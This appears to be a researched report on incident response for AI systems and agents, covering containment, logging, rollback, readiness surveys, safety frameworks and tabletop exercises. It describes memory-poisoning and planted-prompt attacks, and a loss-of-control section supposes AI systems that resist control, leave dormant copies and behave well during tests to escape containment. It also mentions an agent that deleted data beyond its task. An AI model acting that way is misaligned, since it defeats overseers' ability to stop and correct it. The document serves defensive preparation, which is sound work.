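Lowering the temperature looks like the weakest of these measures. It makes outputs more predictable, but it may also make a model follow a planted instruction more reliably. Filters are better in the short term. Microsoft's security team uses lists of blocked inputs to reduce harm in the first hour, but calls them a losing proposition as a permanent fix because attackers adapt.

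In retrieval systems and agents, the hard part of containment is disabling enough to stop the incident without disabling the whole system. The *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), from Japan's AI Safety Institute, recommends containing the smallest possible unit, such as one file or one outside service. If a private document is in the index and nobody can locate it, the team may have to shut down the whole system. Engineers have to build the means to isolate a single document or tool before an incident. The institute also suggests a separate control interface, with higher privileges, that keeps working when the AI system misbehaves. An off switch inside the application may not work if the application stops responding.

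Stopping an agent doesn't stop everything it has started. *AIR* points out that side effects can build up across an agent's steps and tools. If the support agent changed an address, another program may already have printed a label and booked a courier. Responders therefore need to check the systems that act on the agent's changes, and perhaps pause those too. If nobody knows whether a change went through, Agent Axiom's *Incident Response Playbook for Agent Systems* advises marking its status as unknown instead of blindly repeating it. Repeating a refund that had already succeeded would pay the customer twice.

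### Copying evidence before wiping memory

CoSAI tells teams to make forensic copies before containment, while Microsoft tells them to stop the harm first and investigate in parallel. If the support agent is making 40 wrong changes a minute, it will damage another 200 records during five minutes of copying. But resetting its memory straight away may erase the only record of why it acted.

Most of this conflict goes away once the team separates cutting access from deleting data. Revoking the credential stops the changes and leaves the memory intact. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, recommends this kind of quarantine, in which the team pauses the agent's ability to act, revokes its short-lived credentials and keeps the session state for investigators. The team should usually cut access, copy the memory, and then wipe it.

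Pausing the agent is also better than killing its process. An anonymous playbook on the site AI Investigations warns that killing the process destroys the context window (the text the model is currently working from) and anything else in working memory. If the agent is still doing damage and nothing else stops it, the team should kill the process anyway.

Even revoking a credential can remove a lead. In Synergetic Solutions' scenario, a departed contractor's account had created the second credential eleven days earlier. An engineer who deleted that credential without recording its creator, creation date and recent use could lose the link to the contractor's account. Disabling a credential instead of deleting it avoids most of this problem, and taking a screenshot of those details takes only a few seconds.

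An agent's memory needs particular care because an attacker may have written to it long before anyone noticed. CoSAI describes an attack called MINJA, in which someone with no special access sends harmless-looking questions that lead an agent to store misleading notes. The agent later retrieves those notes while answering other people. If the team wipes the memory before investigating, it can no longer tell which note did the damage, who planted it or which customers it affected. CoSAI's sample playbook for this attack sensibly has responders suspend access to the suspect memory, send analysts a snapshot, and confirm what happened before deleting or relabeling the bad entries.

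### Which logs the team needs

Investigators mostly have to work from logs, so the Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man lists what those logs should show: which users and sessions were involved, what prompts and documents the system received, which records it opened, which tools it used, whether data left the organisation, and whether anyone had changed the configuration.

To answer those questions, the team needs the whole input, including the standing instructions, conversation history, retrieved documents and memory entries. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends keeping the inputs and outputs of each model, filter and piece of connecting code, since any of these components may have contributed to the incident.

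The logs should also record the exact model version and its settings. Developers often request a model by a general name, which the provider can point to a newer version at any time. *The AI Incident Runbook* (2026), a post on the personal blog tianpan.co, warns that the team may then be unable to tell which version was answering. Requesting a specific version by its full name avoids this.

An agent's log needs to record each tool call's arguments, result, time and credential, plus an ID that links the call to the rest of the session. CoSAI's list of twelve log fields covers most of this but leaves out the values before and after each change, which the team needs to undo the damage. *SoK* suggests storing hashes of a tool's arguments and results. A hash is a short fingerprint that can reveal tampering, but the team can't use it to recover the original data, such as a customer's old address.

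The agent's own log isn't enough either. In Synergetic Solutions' scenario, a badly worded ticket seems to have caused the incident, judging by that log. But the log of the system receiving the requests shows that somebody had used the same credential from outside the agent's network almost ninety minutes before the ticket existed. *SoK* recommends storing logs on a separate machine where users can add entries but not alter them. Otherwise an agent or intruder with broad permissions could change the evidence.

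Minimal logging, short retention and anonymised inputs protect privacy, but Microsoft notes that they all leave investigators with less information. It advises organisations to settle this trade-off before an incident. For the support agent, a reasonable compromise might be to keep full details of every change for 90 days, with access limited to a few investigators, and to keep much less about conversations that changed nothing.

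Meghnagi and colleagues warn that when investigators use AI to read the logs, the model's safety filters may block analysis of malicious prompts. They suggest arranging access to an alternative model in an isolated environment. CoSAI adds that attackers can target AI analysis tools too. Investigators should also check the agent's explanation of its own behaviour against the logs, since a model can produce a fluent but mistaken account.

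### Restoring the whole system

Rolling back an AI system can take more than one action, because it has several parts and each can be at a different version. Restoring only one part may produce a combination that nobody has tested.

| Part | What to restore | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The exact version that last passed the tests | The provider may have withdrawn it |
| Prompt | The standing instructions written for that version | Wording that suits one model may work badly with another |
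| Tools | The matching definitions and permissions | An old configuration may bring back an excessive permission |
| Memory | Entries that somebody has checked, or a copy from before the attack | The attacker may have planted an entry weeks earlier |
| Index | A new index built from clean documents | The old one may still contain text from a deleted document |
| Data | The correct values in each affected record | A full backup also undoes legitimate changes |

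The index stores each document as a list of numbers that a separate model has calculated, and searches work properly only if the same model processes the question. So an engineer who rolls back that model also has to rebuild the index.

Saving a list of all six parts at every release helps. The AI Safety Institute discusses a formal version called a software bill of materials for AI, a machine-readable inventory of a system's models, datasets and other components. This inventory can show what the team was running but not how the system behaved.

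Rollback can also address the wrong cause. In Synergetic Solutions' scenario, the model's provider released an update the evening before the incident, and an engineer starts preparing a rollback and a note to customers about it. But rolling back the model would not fix the flaw in the records system that lets a request without a customer number reach every customer, or stop whoever else has been using the credential.

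Restoring the data usually takes the most work. Restoring the support agent's database from last night's backup would erase this morning's genuine orders. It is safer to go through the agent's changes one at a time. A script restores the earlier value if the agent's wrong value is still there, and a person decides what to do if somebody has edited the field since. A rollback can't recall emails or parcels that have already gone out, so staff also have to contact the customers concerned.

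### Testing a system whose answers vary

A repaired system may pass a test by luck. Suppose the fault appears in a fraction *f* of runs. The chance that *n* independent runs all look clean is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With a fault that appears one time in ten, a single test will miss it 90% of the time. To bring the chance of missing it down to 5%, the team needs

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *f*),

which is roughly 3/*f* for small *f*. That means 29 clean runs for a fault that appears one time in ten and 299 for one in a hundred.

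Even 299 clean runs might not be enough here, because at 40 changes a minute, a 1% fault rate means 24 wrong changes an hour. The formula also holds only if the tests resemble real use. An attacker won't keep repeating the same prompt, so the tests should vary the wording. Meghnagi and colleagues recommend a standing set of test cases that includes ordinary tasks as well as attacks.

A limit enforced outside the model is much easier to test. If the records system blocks changes to any customer's record except the one on the ticket, that rule holds whatever the model produces, and engineers can test it like ordinary software. A team with such a rule doesn't have to rely entirely on hundreds of clean runs.

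Microsoft recommends watching the system for a period after each stage of a fix, and CoSAI recommends restoring service gradually. The support agent could start by only reading records, then draft changes for staff to approve, and later make a limited number of changes on its own.

Each stage needs someone to approve it. CoSAI calls for leadership approval at key points, but its responsibility matrix has no row for returning a system to service. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, advises deciding in advance who authorises restoration. The manager responsible for the customer records seems a better choice than the engineer who made the repair, who will want it to have worked. The engineer should supply the test results, and the playbook should set the pass mark, so that the manager can judge the results against a fixed standard.

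### A playbook for the support agent

If the support agent makes *r* wrong changes a minute, the total number of wrong changes is *r* multiplied by the minutes it takes to detect the problem, page someone, decide what to do and revoke the agent's credential. All the figures here are invented.

| Stage | Decision made during the incident | Revocation authorised in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
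| Page the engineer | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Decide to revoke | 30 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Revoke the credential | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Total | 55 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Wrong changes at 40 a minute | 2,200 | 1,080 |

Authorising the engineer in advance prevents 1,120 wrong changes without any new technology. The remaining two minutes are for confirming that the alarm is real. The playbook below uses the faster timings and assumes that an automatic check compares tickets with changes every ten minutes.

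| Step and trigger | Owner | Action and access | Time limit | Check | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Page, when the comparison finds five changes outside the agent's tickets | Monitoring engineer, who maintains the alert | Automatic page to the support engineer on call, through the paging service | 5 minutes | The engineer acknowledges | After 3 minutes, page the deputy |
| 2. Confirm, on acknowledgement | Support engineer on call | Compare two flagged changes with their tickets, using read access to both | 2 minutes | The engineer notes the record numbers and the time | If still unsure, go to step 3 |
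| 3. Revoke, if either change is wrong or the time runs out | Support engineer on call | Screenshot and disable all the agent's credentials, then pause its process, using the emergency administrator account | 10 minutes | The records system accepts no change from the agent for two minutes | At minute 6, make records read-only for all software |
| 4. Tell people, once changes stop | Support lead | Send the holding statement and move tickets to staff, using the messaging and ticket systems | 30 minutes | A test customer receives the message | Telephone the customers most at risk |
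| 5. Copy evidence, once changes stop | Security analyst on call | Copy the prompts, memory, session, configuration and both sets of logs to the evidence store, using read access to the agent | 30 minutes | The copies open on another machine | Keep the agent paused and suspend log deletion |
| 6. Find the damage, once the copies open | Database engineer | List every change by the agent and every system that used it, using read access to the logs | 2 hours | The total matches the records system's log | Treat every record the agent could reach as suspect |
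| 7. Correct records, once the list is complete | Database engineer | Restore old values where nobody has edited the field since, using temporary write access | 1 working day | A colleague checks a random sample of 100 | Mark the record as disputed and ask the customer |
| 8. Repair, once investigators agree on a cause | AI engineer | Restore matching versions of all the parts in a test environment, and add the rule that blocks changes outside the ticket | 5 working days | The blocking rule and 299 varied runs all pass | Keep the agent offline and staff on the tickets |
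| 9. Return, once the tests pass | Customer records manager | Approve read-only use, then drafts, then limited changes, using the release system | 1 week for each stage | No change outside a ticket during the stage | Go back one stage, or to step 3 if wrong changes resume |

Steps 4 and 5 have different owners because they run at the same time. Step 2 leads to revocation even when the engineer is unsure, because pausing the support agent unnecessarily takes only a little staff time.

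The ten minutes for revocation is a guess until someone performs the step and times it. *SoK* recommends regular drills that record the time to contain. If the engineer needs 25 minutes, the total becomes 42 minutes and 1,680 wrong changes.

With the decision down to two minutes, detection and revocation take up 20 of the remaining 27 minutes. Running the comparison every minute would cut the total to 18 minutes and 720 changes. Capping the agent at five changes a minute would help even more, since the same 27-minute response would leave 135 wrong records. On a busy morning, the extra requests could wait for staff.

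## Surveys and policy reviews: how many organisations are prepared

Few organisations seem to have anything like that playbook. The most direct figures come from ISACA, a professional association for people who audit, secure and govern computer systems. More than 1,800 security professionals worldwide answered its 2026 *State of Cybersecurity* survey, published on 22 September. *Adopted, Not Rehearsed* (Hinton, 2026) reports that 64% of them said their organisation had run no exercises on AI incidents. Only 8% said it ran them regularly.

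The news article *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds* (Mascellino, 2026) gives a worse figure, 71%, for the share of organisations with no exercises, but that figure is for Europe. It also reports that 3% of organisations have mature, formal runbooks for AI incidents and that 30% have not begun to address their response. Those two figures are probably European as well, because others in the article match ISACA's European results and not its global ones.

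| Answer | Europe (494 people) | Worldwide (over 1,800) |
|---|---|---|
| No exercises on AI incidents | 71% | 64% |
| Regular exercises on AI incidents | 5% | 8% |
| Helped to write AI policy | 60% | 56% |
| Helped to put AI systems into use | 54% | 51% |
| Highly confident in detection and response | 39% | 42% |

European security staff seem to write more policy and rehearse less than their peers elsewhere. Hinton warns that the gap in regular exercises, 5% in Europe against 8% worldwide, may come from sampling, since few Europeans answered. But the worldwide figure includes the Europeans, which hides part of the difference. Without them, roughly 9% have regular exercises and 61% have none. Gaps that size would be unlikely to arise by chance in a random sample.

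The bigger problem is that the respondents chose to answer a professional association's survey, so they aren't a random sample of organisations, and several may work for the same large company. They may also care more about security than most, in which case the true figures are worse. It makes sense to read the survey as showing that most organisations have never rehearsed this, and to ignore the difference between 64% and 71%. If the 3% figure for mature runbooks covers only European respondents, it comes from about 15 people.

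Another 17% include AI incidents in broader cybersecurity exercises, which is a good way to rehearse them and fits Hengesbaugh's advice to build on the existing process, and 16% plan to start running exercises. With the 64% and the 8%, these figures add up to 105%, so some of the groups must overlap. If the 16% all belong to the 64% that have run no exercises, a quarter of that group plans to start.

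According to Hinton, 24% of AI-related exercises cover sensitive data leaking through an AI system, 23% cover phishing or fraud that uses AI, and 21% cover employees misusing generative AI. An exercise on a faked phone call from the chief executive is worth holding, but it tests whether the finance team calls back before paying, and the company has no AI system of its own to switch off. An organisation that truthfully reports an AI exercise may therefore never have practised stopping its own agent.

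Playbooks are more common than exercises, though it is hard to tell by how much. In the worldwide sample, 48% said either that their organisation had no playbook for AI incidents or that they didn't know whether it had one. For the person on call, the effect is much the same, since they can't follow a playbook they don't know about. The other half presumably have some kind of playbook, but if the 3% figure is roughly right, very few of these are mature.

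### What security staff are in a position to know

A security analyst can report fairly reliably whether their company has ever rehearsed an AI incident, because an exercise would normally involve the security team. The analyst could still miss one that the data science department held on its own. It is much harder to report whether the plan would work, especially for someone who has never seen it used.

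In 2026, the incident response firm Sygnia surveyed 600 senior security decision-makers about ordinary cyberattacks. TechTarget's *The incident response mistake 73% of leaders make* reports that 99% of organisations had a formal response plan, but 73% of the leaders said they would not be fully ready to carry it out if a major attack came the next day. Asking only whether a plan existed would have missed this gap. However, "fully ready" is a high bar, and Sygnia sells help to companies that feel unready.

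Insurers ask on their application forms whether a company has plans and playbooks and how often it holds tabletops. Hinton points out that they wrote those questions for conventional incidents, so a company can honestly answer yes without ever having rehearsed an AI scenario.

The answers also depend on whom the pollster asks. The research firm Vanson Bourne surveyed 3,200 IT and security decision-makers in 12 countries for Cohesity, a company that sells data backup and recovery. Hinton reports that 39% said their response and recovery plans comprehensively account for attacks on AI systems. That is much more positive than ISACA's results, possibly because decision-makers are often responsible for the plans and may think better of them than the staff who have to use them. The question also leaves out failures that involve no attacker, such as the one at PocketOS. Only 3% said their plans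 were suited to threats from frontier AI, but respondents may have had quite different threats in mind.

A shortage of people probably explains some of the gap. In ISACA's survey, 58% said their security team was understaffed, and 45% named operating language models securely as a skill their profession lacks, up 12 points in a year. Information Age's *AI attacks driving cybersecurity workers to the brink* (2026) adds that 47% picked incident response as the largest skills gap among recent graduates. Recent graduates are the kind of novices who struggled with vague playbooks in tests by Stevens and colleagues.

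Teams are using AI to make up for part of the shortage. Among those that use it, 41% now automate threat detection and response, up from 32% in 2025. This may well be sensible, but the playbook then also has to cover the case where the tool that reads the alerts runs on the same model as the system that failed, because the team could lose both at once.

### How long it would take to stop a system

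ISACA's *AI Pulse Poll*, a larger poll run earlier in the year, is more relevant to incident responders. More than 3,400 people working in IT audit, governance, cybersecurity, privacy and emerging technology responded. In an early release of the results, ISACA (2026) reported that 56% did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system in a security incident, 32% believed it could do so within an hour, and 7% said it would take longer.

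Some of the 56% may have no reason to know the shutdown time. A privacy officer can be unaware of it while an engineer at the same organisation knows it. So the figure doesn't mean that 56% of organisations would be unable to respond.

More worryingly, most of the 32% who said they could stop an AI system within an hour lack a documented, regularly tested process for shutting down or overriding AI systems. ISACA's *The AI Security Gap*, a commentary on the poll, reports that only 12% of respondents have such a process. Even if all of them are among the 32%, the remaining 20%, or five in eight of that group, do not have one. ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) reports that 39% of respondents did not know whether a documented process existed.

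In an hour, the support agent in the earlier example, which makes 40 wrong changes a minute, would wrongly change 2,400 records. Compare the Cloud's *Most European Organisations Cannot Say How Quickly They Could Shut Down* reports that 21% of the 681 European respondents said they could halt a system within half an hour. Stopping the agent after half an hour would still leave 1,200 wrong records.

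Speed matters less when a person checks each action first. But only 36% of respondents said people approve most AI-generated actions before they happen. Another 26% said people review a selection afterwards, and 11% said people step in only when something alerts them. A fifth did not know what oversight their organisation had.

The poll also asked who would be ultimately responsible if an AI system caused harm. The most common answer was the board or executives, at 28%, followed by the chief information or technology officer at 18% and the chief information security officer at 13%. Another 20% did not know. An organisation can decide who would be to blame for harm without deciding who may switch the system off, and a board cannot be expected to make that second decision within 15 minutes in the middle of the night.

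A more useful survey would record when somebody last shut the system down on purpose and how many minutes it took, because respondents who had never done it would have to leave the answer blank. For now, the 12% with a regularly tested process is probably the best single estimate of how many organisations are prepared for a real incident, though this depends on what each respondent means by "tested".

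### How experts rank playbooks against other work

With so few organisations prepared, writing more playbooks seems an obvious step, and *AI Security Priorities* partly supports it. Participants in the study ranked playbooks third among areas of work for cost-effectiveness, meaning the security gained for the effort and money spent, but outside the top ten for importance. Gekker and colleagues based the cost-effectiveness ranking on structured interviews and refined the results in a workshop.

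The two rankings suggest that participants considered playbooks good value but thought other measures would do more for security. A national strategy to deter governments from stealing or sabotaging AI systems ranked first for importance, though it would presumably be slow and expensive. Permission frameworks that limit what AI agents can do ranked third. Their high ranking is consistent with the support agent calculation, in which capping the number of changes per minute prevented more damage than speeding up the human response.

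This ranking reflects the judgement of just over 20 people, and nobody measured what any playbook cost or saved. Employees of Irregular, an AI security firm that sells red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), helped design the interviews and the workshop. Standards for red-teaming ranked second for cost-effectiveness, and the disclosure by Gekker and colleagues lists them among the recommendations that could benefit the firm. It does not list playbooks, so this conflict bears less on their ranking. RAND, the research organisation where several of the authors work, had independent reviewers check the method, and those reviewers were given the disclosure.

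The participants were rating an effort to develop coordinated frameworks for whole supply chains, including how companies report incidents, so the ranking also doesn't directly show whether a single deployer, such as a small firm, should spend a week on its own playbook. It probably should, since a week is a small commitment.

### What frontier developers promise in public

Deployers depend partly on how well the developers of their models have prepared. After the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, twelve developers of the most capable models published frontier safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will manage catastrophic risks. These are closer to an incident response plan than to a playbook, and much of their content covers the period before a release. In frontier safety, "containment measures" usually means security controls that stop people from stealing a model or the model from escaping,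 while in incident response containment means limiting harm that has already started.

The central mechanism is an if-then rule. The developer chooses a measurable sign of danger, such as a score on a test of hacking ability, and a measurable standard of protection. If a model shows that sign, the developer has to meet the standard, and a developer that can't should pause development or deployment. On paper, this closely resembles a trigger and an action in a playbook.

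Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. They calculated that a developer would score 54% if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion.

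| Area | Median score | Score from copying the best practice on each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governing risks | 20% | 75% |

Governance has the widest gap, and it is also the area closest to an escalation path, since it covers who decides, who checks and who can object. A developer could improve its governance by copying its competitors, without any new science.

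Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps like pausing development, and Stelling and colleagues found it unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto. A step that reads "we may consider pausing development" has the same defects as "isolate the model", and nobody could tell afterwards whether the company had carried it out.

One criterion was whether a company has a dedicated executive in charge of risk. Anthropic scored 75% for describing a similar position in detail. Microsoft, G42 and Cohere each scored 25% for mentioning a related role, and the other eight companies scored zero. Cohere ranked last overall but did better here than most of its competitors, so the overall ranking is a poor guide to any one part of a company's preparations. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors. That matters for exercises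 because someone who did not run the exercise should check that the company fixed what went wrong.

Anthropic's framework also included a promise to run exercises to test its readiness for incidents. That is a better commitment than most, but it doesn't require the company to publish the results. The company could keep its promise with a one-hour conversation, so a customer or regulator would want to know at least when the last exercise took place, what the scenario was, which steps failed and whether anyone had fixed them.

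The scores may not reflect actual readiness. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that written commitments may not match what companies do, that they scored the presence of commitments and not their quality, and that scoring involves judgement. A developer might have excellent runbooks that it keeps private so that attackers can't study them. Developers also revise their frameworks, so the scores describe the versions in force at the time of the 2025 review. Some revisions had weakened a commitment without a clear explanation.

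The law may also encourage companies to write vague plans. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. It is much easier to break a promise to revoke a stolen credential within ten minutes than a promise to respond "as appropriate". Companies might write more useful public plans if regulators asked for specific contents, such as an exercise date and a measured shutdown time, instead of leaving the level of detail to each developer.

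### Plans for losing control of a model

The frameworks are weakest on loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system. Stelling and colleagues call the mitigations for it "vastly underdeveloped" and say that most developers describe open research questions instead of measures.

Researchers outside the companies have begun to write response plans instead. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) reviews the earlier ones. RAND published two in 2025. Somani and colleagues focus on how ready organisations are and how they would coordinate, while Boudreaux and colleagues argue that planning is urgent and outline the institutions it would need. Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, wrote a loss-of-control playbook the same year. Gruetzemacher considers it the most thorough and specific plan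 so far.

The plans don't all cover the same events. Gruetzemacher uses a strict definition from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which covers only cases where nobody controls the AI systems any longer and regaining control would be enormously costly or impossible. The PocketOS deletion wouldn't qualify, since nothing suggests anyone struggled to stop the agent afterwards. The earlier plans use broader definitions. An organisation that borrows from several plans needs to choose one definition, or its staff will disagree about whether to declare an incident.

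Gruetzemacher distinguishes adversarial incidents from accidental ones because they call for different responses. In an adversarial incident, the AI system deliberately works against human control and adapts to whatever responders do, so responders need a series of increasingly strong measures. An accidental incident arises from the way systems interact, for example when many agents compete for electricity or money faster than people can follow. Disconnecting the systems ends the incident, so automatic circuit-breakers work well here, like the rules that halt trading when a stock market falls too fast.

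| Class of response | Adversarial incident | Accidental incident |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, other AI systems as a countermeasure | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, human checkpoints |
| 1 | Splitting or shutting networks, denying computing power, an international response | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting national networks |
| 2 | Shutting down power or production, even at catastrophic cost | Shutdowns across several countries, cutting links between their infrastructure |

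A single company could carry out most of the measures in the first row, so those belong in a developer's playbook. The company could name the owner of each kill switch and time how long the switch takes to work. The rest require governments, network operators and power companies. For those, a developer's playbook can settle only a few things, such as whom to call, what evidence to send and who may speak for the company. Gruetzemacher thinks that organisations could install circuit-breakers now with little political difficulty, but that the stronger adversarial measures need the kind of authorisation used in national security.

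After containing the system, responders have to neutralise the threat before they relax any restrictions, because the system might have left dormant copies on other devices. Ordinary incident response similarly requires removing the cause before restoring service, but checking that it has been removed is harder here. The 299 clean runs in the support agent's playbook are informative only if the system behaves the same way in tests as in use, and a model trying to escape containment would have good reason to behave well during tests.

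Gruetzemacher deliberately leaves detection and verification out of the plan, which is a large gap at its start, and argues that the response should still work even if both are working poorly. That is plausible for a circuit-breaker that trips automatically and resets quickly. It is much less plausible for cutting the power to a region, because somebody would have to give that order and would want to know how likely it was that the alarm was real.

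The shutdown rule from the customer-service example gives a rough idea of how likely a real incident must be to justify a shutdown. If a needless shutdown would do a tenth as much harm as waiting during a real incident, the threshold is about 9%. If backup power in hospitals and food stocks in shops reduced the harm from a needless shutdown to a hundredth of the harm from waiting, the threshold would fall to about 1%.

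These ratios are invented, and nobody can confidently estimate the harm from waiting in such an event. But they show why Gruetzemacher puts so much weight on resilience, including food supplies, medicines and spare power capacity. Officials who know that a shutdown will be survivable are more likely to order one in time. Similarly, on a much smaller scale, a developer whose customers can switch to another model for an afternoon will find it easier to turn its own model off.

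## Reports from tabletop exercises on AI incidents

Organisations have to first test their plans for the worst AI incidents, such as a regional blackout, in a meeting, because they can't cause one to rehearse their response. They often start with a meeting for smaller incidents too, because it is easy to arrange. Organisations rarely publish what they learn from these exercises. The best-known are two that the US government ran in 2024, and even for those the public record contains much more about who attended than about what went wrong.

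### How to build a tabletop

The design starts with an objective, which works best as a question whose answer could expose a weakness. "Raise awareness of AI risk" is a poor objective because any meeting on the subject would achieve it. For the support agent that edits the wrong customer records, a better one would be "On a Sunday night, would everyone agree on who has the authority to stop the agent?" The scenario then has to make participants answer that question, for instance by having the incident commander unreachable on a flight.

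The participants should be the people who would make the decisions, or their deputies. In this exercise, they might be the support engineer on call, the deputy commander, an AI engineer, the support lead, a lawyer and a communications officer. A facilitator runs the session and hands out the injects at set times. One or two observers stay out of the discussion and record who decided what and what the participants took for granted. It helps if the observers didn't write the playbook, since its author tends to interpret a vague answer as the right one.

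| Minute | Time in the story | Inject | Who receives it | What the observers listen for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 02:10 | Monitoring reports five changes outside the agent's tickets | Support engineer | Does the engineer act, or look for permission? |
| 10 | 02:16 | The commander's phone goes to voicemail | Support engineer | Who takes over, and with what powers? |
| 25 | 02:40 | The engineer has disabled the agent's credential, but wrong changes continue | AI engineer | Does anyone know the fallback? |
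| 40 | 05:30 | A courier asks why 300 parcels have new addresses | Support lead | Has anyone thought about the systems that use the agent's changes? |
| 55 | 07:40 | A journalist asks whether an AI has corrupted customers' accounts | Communications officer and lawyer | Who approves the statement? |
| 65 | 09:00 | The model's developer sends an automated reply | AI engineer | Does the plan depend on a real one? |

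After the second inject, the facilitator could ask everyone to write down, without talking, who can now order the shutdown. Six people who would all have agreed with the first answer given aloud may write three different names.

The debrief should follow immediately, while people still remember what confused them. The participants speak first, then the observers read out their notes, and the group compares both with the playbook. Each problem then becomes an action with an owner and a date. "The support lead will add the deputy's shutdown authority to the playbook by 14 March" is specific enough for others to check whether it happened, unlike "Improve communication". CoSAI asks for owners and deadlines after real incidents and wants teams to track each action to completion. The same rule suits exercises, because otherwise the next tabletop is likely to expose the same gap.

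CoSAI recommends holding a tabletop every quarter, with a different type of scenario each time and people from several departments. It gives no evidence for that frequency, and a company of 30 people might reasonably hold one or two a year. Varying the scenarios probably matters more than how often the exercises happen, since a team that has rehearsed a data leak four times may still not know how to respond to an incident involving an AI agent.

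CoSAI also lists three kinds of hands-on practice alongside the tabletop. In technical drills, staff analyse logs, test containment and recovery, and measure their response times. In cross-functional exercises, the whole team tests communication channels and escalation, and practises notifying regulators. In adversarial simulations, a red team attacks the system, for example by prompt injection, to find out whether anyone detects it. CoSAI doesn't suggest how often to run these exercises. That seems a mistake, because an organisation short of time will probably run only the tabletop, which does have a schedule.

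### Two exercises in 2024

On 13 June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held the federal government's first tabletop with private companies on AI security incidents. More than 50 specialists took part in the four-hour exercise at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), a partnership between government and industry, led the session. The companies included Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Palantir and several smaller firms that sell security for AI systems. CyberScoop (2024) reports that the agencies taking part included the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Department of Defense, and that observers attended from Australia, Britain, New Zealand and Canada.

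The scenario was a cyberattack involving an AI-enabled system. FedScoop's *CISA leads its first tabletop exercise for AI cybersecurity* reports that it had three modules, whose details CISA did not disclose at the time. The discussion focused on understanding AI-related incidents, identifying what information people needed to share, and improving cooperation between companies and the government. CISA's web page *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* adds that CISA wanted to see how companies would respond to a "multistage AI incident" and where company and government response plans needed work.

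An incident in several stages suits those aims because what a company can usefully share changes as it learns more. In the first hour, an AI provider may know only that one customer's system is behaving oddly. By the next day it may have the malicious prompt, which every other customer of the same model would want to search for in their own logs. If the exercise covers only the first hour, participants don't have to decide whether to share the prompt or consider whether their lawyers would allow it.

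The second exercise, in September 2024, used a scenario set in financial services. CISA used it to test a draft playbook with AI companies and with critical infrastructure operators that were integrating AI into their work. Including the operators filled a gap, because most of the companies named in June build AI, supply the technology behind it or sell security for it, and a bank that runs an AI system may well be the first to notice that something is wrong. A tabletop is also a good way to test a draft, since participants can point to the sentences that don't work.

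Very little is public about what participants found. Some told Axios that an attack on an AI system requires a different playbook from an ordinary hack (*Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*, 2024). Cisco's *Enhancing AI security incident response through collaborative exercises* lists "Collaboration is key!" as the first lesson from the June session. The company comments that CISA published are all favourable, and several come from firms that sell AI security products.

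CISA's page offers the first scenario for other organisations to reuse. It lists no scenario for the second exercise and no findings from either, so outsiders can't tell which decisions took too long or what CISA changed in the draft as a result. A finding like "it took us 40 minutes to agree who should warn the other customers" would have helped other organisations more than all the endorsements. There may be good reasons to keep such findings private, since companies speak more freely when nobody will publish their mistakes. Without them, though, the exercises show that this kind of meeting is possible but are only weak evidence that it works.

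### What became of the playbook

CISA had planned to publish an "AI Security Incident Collaboration Playbook" by the end of 2024. It came out in January 2025 as the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*. The new title fits the contents, which CISA describes as a guide to voluntary information sharing among AI providers, developers and adopters. The playbook helps a company decide what to tell CISA and its partners about an attack or a vulnerability, and explains what CISA may do with the information.

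That helps with one step of a response, informing the authorities. It doesn't give the other steps, so it won't help an engineer who needs to stop the support agent at 02:10. It also concerns cybersecurity, so it doesn't cover an agent that goes outside its task with no attacker involved, as at PocketOS.

Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, promised regular updates. CISA has since archived the announcement under a notice that archived material may not reflect current policy or programmes. The notice applies to the press release and doesn't prove that CISA has dropped the playbook. But the agency has lost roughly a third of its staff, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *House Democrats want answers on what CISA lost in workforce cuts*. In October 2026 CISA announced a yearlong review of its capabilities as it rebuilds, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA plans service review, sharper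 focus on critical infrastructure threats*. A week later, Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reported that public discussion of the new task force had left CISA out. A company whose plan includes a call to CISA should probably check that the contact still works and what help it would get.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026) covers much of what the earlier playbook omitted. It is voluntary guidance, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It uses the administration's term "super intelligence" for AI. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's policies or security measures. It recommends drills and simulations of such incidents, covering detection, response, recovery and reporting.

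In a footnote to the guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA count an agent's action as instructed if an attacker's planted prompt caused it, so the action isn't the primary cause of a control incident. Suppose the support agent changes 200 addresses. The 2025 playbook applies if a planted prompt caused the changes, and the 2026 guidance applies if the agent made them unprompted. At 02:10 nobody knows which happened, and the first steps are the same either way. A company's own playbook therefore has to start from what staff can see, and a good tabletop would withhold the cause until the end to check that people can act without knowing it.

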